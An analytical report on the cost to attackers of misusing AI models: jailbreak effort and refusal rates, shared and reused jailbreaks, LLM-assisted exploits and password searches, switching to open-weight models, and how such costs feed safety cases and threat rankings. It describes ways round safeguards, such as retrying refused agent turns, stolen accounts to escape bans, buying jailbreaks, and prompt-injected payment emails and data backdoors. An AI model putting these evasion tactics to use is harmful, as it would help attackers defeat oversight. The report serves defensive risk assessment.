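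Attack costs may have risen again with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which required both forbidden help and good performance on hacking tasks. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it took measures against. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get past Astra's refusals, up from 2.4, and would still have to get past the filters. These results are not in expert hours, so they cannot be added to AISI's series.

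Safeguards can also get slightly worse from one release to the next. In OpenAI's tests of severe biological requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 94.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 99.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cover the models' responses without the filters around them.

### Investment explains more than capability

Newer models are usually more capable, but this seems to explain little of why they take longer to break. AISI tested the link with data from a public attack contest it ran with Gray Swan. The models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in defences.

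The statistic alone does not establish this, because it does not show what explains the other 90 per cent. Better evidence is that one model took five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. The model's capability was the same in both cases, but its developer had put extra work into blocking biological requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break for biological misuse and others about five hours.

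Greater capability can even help an attacker. AISI points out that a capable model may understand a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. A company that releases a better model without improving the monitor could therefore make attacks cheaper.

The 40-fold increase between the first two models in the table thus applies to one heavily defended subject. AISI saw much less progress on other subjects and at some other companies.

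### Sharing a discovery

The ten-minute result shows how cheap an attack becomes once someone else has developed it. At an assumed $100 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $700. If the expert then published the jailbreak and the next person could apply it in ten minutes, that person's labour would cost about $17.

The cost of an attack rises again when the provider blocks the published method. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks reported for earlier models, and none of the cyber jailbreaks produced a working exploit that met its criteria. An attacker who relied on old jailbreaks would have had to find a new one.

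Complicated attacks are harder for others to reproduce. Running Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Anthropic's filters cost only $330 in fees, but AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Four weeks of full-time work at $100 an hour would cost $16,000, nearly 50 times the fees. If that researcher shared the finished program, the next user could avoid most of the labour. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against this attack, so the $330 figure applies to the filters of late 2025.

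### Cheaper models and smaller targets

Falling costs can also make new kinds of crime profitable. In their May 2025 paper on monetising exploits, Carlini and colleagues express the value of an attack to a criminal as

value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − development cost

Development cost covers finding a flaw and writing the exploit. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it affordable to tailor an attack to each of many victims and to attack programs with few users.

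Suppose a criminal earns $1 from each user of a vulnerable program. A program with 10 million users is worth attacking even if the exploit costs $1 million. A program with 10,000 users may be much easier to break, but if the exploit costs $50,000, the criminal loses $40,000. If a language model reduces that cost to $1,000, the same attack makes a profit of $9,000. Programs with few users have often escaped attack because an exploit would cost more than it earned, and they lose this protection as exploits get cheaper to develop.

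The researchers tested the other half of the argument, that attackers can earn more from each victim, on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They imagined a criminal who had already broken into a computer and wanted to find passwords in its files. An older search tool processed all the emails for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with just under 70 per cent of its results correct. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with more than 95 per cent correct.

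Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice if each password is worth more than $0.40, assuming that weeding out wrong results costs nothing. The rounded figures suggest a somewhat lower threshold of 20 to 33 cents, because the model finds about 300 more passwords for an extra $58.50 to $98.50. If the model's price fell tenfold, the threshold would drop to about 2 or 3 cents. People shared passwords by email more often in Enron's day, so the same search of a modern inbox would probably find fewer.

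Prices had already fallen further than that. GPT-4o-mini cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 did at launch, and it was better at finding the passwords. Harder searches remained expensive in 2025. Only one of the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reliably work out from an employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a criminal might use for blackmail. Running it on the whole email collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that would be $20 per employee, too much for most indiscriminate attacks but very little for a criminal who had already identified a rich victim.

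Attackers can also save money by using the same model more efficiently. In AISI's hacking tests, improving the software that gave a model its tools and instructions let it reach the same success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens. At a fixed price per token, a $100 task would cost about $13. The improvements took two weeks of concentrated work, but anyone who obtained the software could use it without repeating the work.

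### Agents that do skilled work

Carlini and colleagues also used a model to search 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for security flaws. The search cost $270 in fees. The model flagged 54 extensions as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed flaws in 19, three of them serious. The fees come to $90 per serious flaw, but the researchers had to check every flagged extension themselves. If each check took an hour at $50, the total would be $990 per serious flaw. The researchers judged such attacks unprofitable at 2025 prices.

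Newer models have passed several of the limits the paper described. In 2025, models were not good at finding unknown flaws in popular software, and the model used on the extensions could not produce working exploits. OpenAI now says GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert-led assessments, it found such flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The paper's expectation that models would do little for the most sophisticated attackers is therefore also out of date.

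Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose security design experts had reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to break in. AISI had expected the test to last much longer. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an outside attacker would first have to pay for a jailbreak.

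Some skilled work no longer requires a closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test by the research organisation in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 wrote exploits for flaws in the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published fixes for these flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

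At 50 cents per victim, a criminal would need 2,000 victims to recover the cost of a $1,000 exploit, and would have to reach them before most users received the update. Cheaper exploits also weaken attackers' main reason for reusing old ones, so the long delays in Allodi and colleagues' data may no longer be typical.

Agents also affect which jailbreaks are useful. A serious hacking task can take hundreds of turns, and OpenAI argues that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would face exponentially rising costs. This argument holds if a single refusal ends the task. With a 95 per cent chance of success on each turn, the chance of completing 100 turns is only 0.6 per cent. But an attacker who could retry each refused turn would need only about 105 attempts on average to complete all 100. One-off jailbreaks are therefore much less useful when the provider stops the task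 or closes the account after a refusal.

### Switching to another model

An attacker does not have to break the best-protected model if another one can do the job. The cost of using a model for harm is therefore

attacker's cost = minimum over adequate models of (cost of bypassing safeguards + cost of running the model)

For example, a closed model might cost $5,000 to jailbreak and $50 to run for a particular task. If an open-weight model is also good enough, and costs $20 to strip of its refusals and $100 to run, the attacker pays $120. Raising the cost of the jailbreak to $50,000 would not change that. If only the closed model is good enough, the same increase raises the attacker's cost from $5,050 to $50,050.

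Open-weight models can cost less to run than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that leading open-weight models scored close to the best closed models on a general index, at 30 to 60 per cent of the price.

How long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

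Even this estimate depends on when it is made. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score at the start of September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If the two models were equally good at some harmful task, Fable 5.1's safeguards could have kept that ability from attackers for only those 64 days. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match it.

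Other estimates give longer gaps, especially for hacking. Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| What is compared | Open-weight models' lag | Source |
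|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
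| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The longer gap on private benchmarks may arise because developers can tune their models to public questions. Open-weight models might then be less useful to an attacker with an unusual task than their public scores suggest. For hacking, six or seven months is a better estimate of the gap than three, although a criminal does not have to wait if today's open-weight models can already do the task.

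None of these estimates measures dangerous biological knowledge. The gap in that knowledge could be quite different, because a developer can leave harmful material out of a model's training data. AISI describes early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but it is unclear how well the method works in practice. A model trained this way could match a closed model on a general index and still be much less useful to someone seeking a weapon.

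AISI expects that keeping any given ability behind safeguards will become harder, because the cost of building a model with that ability falls quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. Six months may be enough for defenders to find and patch many software flaws using the new models, but it is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

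## How cost evidence should enter safety cases and deployment priorities

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know how long a jailbreak takes, who would spend that time, what they would gain, and how much harm would follow. A figure such as "seven hours to jailbreak" covers only the first of these. The developer can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting.

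The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the dangerous task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability case. It does not depend on attackers' costs, because a jailbreak would yield nothing dangerous. Once a model can do the task, the developer has to argue that safeguards stop attackers from using that ability, and whether they do depends on what attackers can afford.

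### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year. It considers "novice" attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That limit is above the one for RAND's second category of attacker and far below the one for the third. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

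Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the project. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's evasion curve plots the requests answered against the time spent.

The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. It doesn't actually ban them because they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

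The next step converts the curve into a chance of success. Let *p*_pre(*t*) be the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds with an unprotected model, *Q* the number of requests the attacker makes per unit of time, and *E*(*r*) the total time spent evading safeguards for *r* requests. With safeguards, the chance of success *p*_post satisfies

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

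The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend, the expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The harm the assistant adds is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

Suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack, each works on it for 100 days, and a success kills 1,000 people. Each person has a 0.01 per cent chance of success without the assistant and a 0.1 per cent chance with an unsafeguarded version, and these chances are proportional to the time spent. Expected deaths are therefore 5 a year without the assistant and 50 with it. If attackers need three answers for each day's work, and evading safeguards adds a day for each answer, a day's work takes four days. They then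 make 25 days' progress in 100 days, which reduces expected deaths from 50 to 12.5 a year. The safeguarded assistant raises expected deaths by 7.5 a year compared with no assistant, which is below the developer's limit of 10.

### What a tenfold error does

The table changes one input at a time in that example.

| Input that is wrong | Assumed | True value | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
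| None | – | – | 7.5 |
| Time to evade safeguards, per request | 1 day | 0.1 day | 33.5 |
| Part of that time that comes from bans | 0.6 day | 0.06 day | 16.0 |
| Requests needed per day of work | 3 | 0.3 | 33.5 |
| Length of an attempt | 100 days | 1,000 days | 75 |
| Attempts per year | 50 | 500 | 75 |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 120 |

Each of these errors takes the assistant over the limit. Jailbreak experiments can measure the evasion time, but not how many people will try or how long they will persist, so the developer depends on expert judgement for those inputs.

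The measured evasion time will be too high if the testers are less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring contractors for their record of evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. Testers should have everything a novice could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to black markets. They may also choose the easiest requests first, although a real attacker would need answers to particular questions.

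The estimate of how much bans delay an attacker is probably weaker. A red team cannot legally use stolen accounts, so the developer has to ask experts how much time stolen accounts would save. Several of the real attackers described earlier used stolen API keys, which can remove most of the delay.

Clymer and colleagues suggest assuming a high number of requests per day to be cautious. But if the other inputs to their formula stay the same, a higher number makes the result less cautious, because it assumes that attackers have to get past the safeguards more often. An attacker who needs only a few answers loses little time to the safeguards, as the fourth row of the table shows.

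The formula does not include money, but money can change the evasion time abruptly. A novice with $30,000 cannot buy a $50,000 jailbreak, but if the true price is $5,000, the novice can buy it and skip the search. The developer in the example therefore buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever their price falls to what a novice might pay.

The formula can also overstate how much safeguards help. If each request took ten days of evasion, it would give 1.6 expected deaths, fewer than the 5 with no assistant. The formula assumes that people keep using the assistant even when they would do better without it. In that case, the sensible estimate of added harm is zero.

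The developer also has to respond if the safeguards fail after release. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer that can repair or restrict the assistant within one month has time to spare. If risk rose ten times as fast, it would pass the limit in about nine days, and a month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem, which is urgent because hacking agents can break into a network within hours.

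The complete safety case must support three claims: that no other route to harm could take the assistant over the limit, that safeguards and repairs keep this route below it, and that the safeguards stay in place. The first claim includes the decision to leave out experts and well-funded groups, so the developer needs evidence for that too.

Making every input pessimistic can inflate the estimate too much. Three tenfold margins could together multiply it by 1,000, and few useful products would pass. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model and warn that excessive caution amounts to crying wolf. A developer could instead publish a table like the one above and explain which of the errors it can rule out.

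### The AI Security Institute's guidance

Several of the paper's researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the argument follows the institute's guidance. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps, in which the developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and justifies its conclusion. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as a way to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

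The developer should set the attacker's budget in the first step, before anyone has seen the test results. A developer that already knows a jailbreak costs $20,000 will be tempted to assume that attackers can spend only $10,000. Evidence from FAR.AI's Minimal Standard would enter at the third step, alongside tests with the adaptive attacks that the standard leaves out.

### Which attackers the companies plan for

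The leading companies describe attackers mostly in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out what each company does as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI does the same in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

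| Document | Danger | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | "individual users and relatively small teams" |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" |
| Anthropic | Models that automate AI research | Teams backed by leading states, and the company's own employees |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" |
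| Google | Cyberattacks | None |
| OpenAI, middle tier | Chemical and biological weapons | "novice actors" |
| OpenAI, middle tier | Cyberattacks | "small organizations" |

Anthropic's entries are recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to meet the first continuously, but says it cannot commit to following them all unilaterally. In its own plan for known weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This standard is relative to an earlier product, so it does not specify how much an attacker would have to spend. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

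Companies have treated insider threats differently, and Anthropic's approach has changed over time. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. Its current policy recommends that developers of the most advanced models guard against everyone, including the chief executive. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough against insider misuse for now.

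Most of these attacker descriptions are too vague to compare with a price. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and gives no budget. Boko Haram's AI units could count as novices by education, but not by resources, because they have foreign trainers. A budget in money, people and months, like those in RAND's categories, would show whether a $20,000 jailbreak matters.

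The frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A plot that could kill 100 people therefore falls under only the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

OpenAI lists three claims that a developer can make about malicious users: they can't get past the model's refusals, monitors will catch them before they do much harm, or only people the company trusts have access. Each claim corresponds to a different attacker cost. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. An outsider would have to steal or fake an approved account as well as find a jailbreak, but legitimate security researchers outside that group would also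 have to wait.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how strong the evidence for these claims must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The framework may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it.

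Google and OpenAI both consider that attackers could switch to another company's model. OpenAI would relax its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it promises to stay more protective than the other company. Google also considers how often people have attempted similar misuse. These counts are useful evidence for common fraud, but they miss undetected attempts.

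### Is ten hours of effort a barrier?

Some AI risk researchers argue that a skilled person can jailbreak almost any model in about ten hours, and that this is trivial compared with the work of making a biological weapon. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent roughly 3,000 laboratory hours per completion, about 300 times as long.

The example safety case supports this argument when the jailbreak is reusable. If its attackers spend two days finding a universal jailbreak and can then ask anything, they still make 98 days' progress in 100, and the assistant adds 44 deaths a year. If the jailbreak took ten times as long to find, they would still have 80 days left, and the assistant would add 35 deaths a year. Requiring a day's work for every request reduced the figure to 7.5.

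Defenders of safeguards reply that most people who might misuse a model are much less committed. This is convincing for petty fraud, where ten hours of work could be worth more than the crime earns. It is less convincing for weapons, because someone who gives up after ten hours would probably never have finished the project. The barrier could still matter if early answers gradually make people more committed, but there is little evidence about how often that happens.

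Clymer and colleagues compare the time spent on jailbreaking with the time the model's help would save, which may be a better comparison than the length of the whole project. Someone who expects to save 200 hours should be willing to spend ten on a jailbreak, but someone who expects to save only five should use a textbook instead. A ten-hour jailbreak will therefore deter fewer people as models become more helpful.

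The risk of detection is a better argument for safeguards than the hours an attack takes. If ten hours of attempts require 300 messages, and each message has an independent 1 per cent chance of leading to an investigation, the chance of at least one investigation is 95 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per message, it is 26 per cent. Adding a few hours to the evasion curve for each ban understates this risk, because an arrest ends the project. Companies can also respond without banning the user. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as potentially high risk, so attempts that get a user flagged can make later ones harder.

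Stolen accounts and copied jailbreaks reduce this risk, and a provider that only closes accounts gives attackers little to fear.

On present evidence, a one-off search of ten hours is a weak barrier to a committed group. Safeguards offer more protection when every new request takes effort and failed attempts can lead to an investigation. Researchers could help settle the dispute by measuring how long testers take to get their first, second and tenth answers.

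### Ranking four threats to one product

This example uses an invented company that sells an AI assistant to small businesses. The company trained the model itself and keeps the weights private. The assistant answers questions on any subject, reads email and can pay invoices. The figures below are also invented, except the laboratory cost, which comes from the earlier estimate based on the trial by Hong and colleagues.

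| Threat | Access needed | Attacker's cost | Attacker's gain | Capable attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with hidden instructions to make payments | A customer's email address | $3,000 per campaign | $8,000 per campaign | 2,000 |
| Theft of customers' API keys | A key left in public code | $200 per key | $1,000 per key | 3,000 |
| Jailbreak for help with a biological weapon | An ordinary account | $500, then at least $60,000 of laboratory work | Not financial | 20 |
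| Backdoor planted in training data | Web pages that the company collects | At least $10,000 | Uncertain, and months away | 100 |

The first two threats meet the profit condition, so the company should expect criminals to repeat them. The backdoor probably doesn't meet it, and the condition doesn't apply to the biological attackers.

The company estimates yearly losses by multiplying the number of capable attackers, how often each succeeds, and the loss per success. For the biological threat, it counts only the additional successes due to its assistant, and it values 1,000 deaths at $10 billion.

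| Threat | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss | Yearly cost of defence | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment emails | 40 | $20,000 | $800,000 | $160,000 (confirm every new payee) | $640,000 |
| Stolen keys | 300 | $1,500 | $450,000 | $50,000 (spending alerts) | $315,000 |
| Biological weapon | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | $100,000 | $500,000 (filters and a response team) | $90,000 |
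| Backdoor | 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | $400,000 (extra data screening) | $25,000 |

Payment emails cause the largest expected loss, but if the company can afford only one defence at first, it should choose spending alerts. The alerts prevent $6.30 of loss for each dollar spent, compared with $4 for payment confirmation, so both are worth buying.

Even if backdoors are ten times as likely as the company thinks, the extra data screening would cost $400,000 and prevent only $250,000 of losses. Payment confirmation would also limit what a backdoored assistant could do.

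The company's estimate for payment emails could easily be wrong, since there is little evidence so far of real losses. If there were only four successful campaigns a year, confirmation would cost $160,000 and prevent only $64,000 of losses. But the company can record suspicious payments for a few months, compensate any victims and revise its estimate. Expected loss is a good guide when the company can afford its mistakes and learn from them.

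If the assistant adds ten times as many successful biological attacks as assumed, the biological threat moves from third place to first, with an expected loss of $1 million, and the filters are worth their cost. If it adds a tenth as many, the threat falls to last and the filters are not worth it. We can't learn from experience which estimate is right, because ten years without an attack would be almost certain under all three estimates. Nor could any payment undo the harm from an attack.

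The company should therefore use a worst-case test within a stated budget. For example, it could give five experienced testers $30,000 and six months to try to get sustained help from the assistant with any stage that a similar group could not complete without it. If they succeed, the company has to strengthen the filters, remove the assistant's help with that part of biology, or keep the product off the market. The company does not have to guess how many such groups exist, but it could choose the wrong budget, so it should repeat the test with $300,000 to learn whether a tenfold error would change the result.

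Many companies could not afford such a test on their own. A company that builds on another developer's model could ask that developer for the evidence and spend its own budget mainly on payments and keys.

### What an attack paper should report

A paper that reports only an 80 per cent attack success rate gives a company almost nothing to enter in these calculations. The table lists what would help.

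| What to report | How a company can use it |
|---|---|
| Access to weights, token probabilities, filter scores or accounts exempt from bans | To judge whether an outsider could do the same |
| Money, computation, queries and working hours spent on discovery, including failures | To compare the cost with attackers' budgets |
| Time, skill and money needed to use the finished attack on a new request | To estimate the risk if the method leaks |
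| Success on each request at several levels of effort | To draw an evasion curve |
| Number of queries the provider flagged | To add the cost of bans and the chance of an investigation |
| Quality of the answers compared with an unprotected model's | To estimate what the attacker gains |
| Results of the simplest known attacks on the same requests | To find out whether anyone would need the new one |
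| Model version, safeguards, date and any later repairs | To know when the estimate is out of date |

Suppose a paper reports that a specialist spent 60 hours and $400 in fees finding a universal jailbreak, that the provider flagged 900 of the specialist's 12,000 queries, and that a newcomer given the written method then needed 20 minutes for each new request. If the specialist loses one account for every 50 flags and each replacement costs $5, as assumed earlier, replacing banned accounts adds only $90.

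The company can also put these times into the example safety case. The search takes 60 hours of expert work, or seven and a half eight-hour days. After that, each day's work needs three requests, which add an hour. An attacker with 100 days therefore makes about 82 days' progress, and the assistant adds about 36 deaths a year. If the method leaks and nobody has to repeat the search, the assistant adds about 39. Both figures are far above the limit of 10, so the company would need to block the method before release, despite the time the search takes. Researchers can publish all of these figures and give the working method only to the provider.
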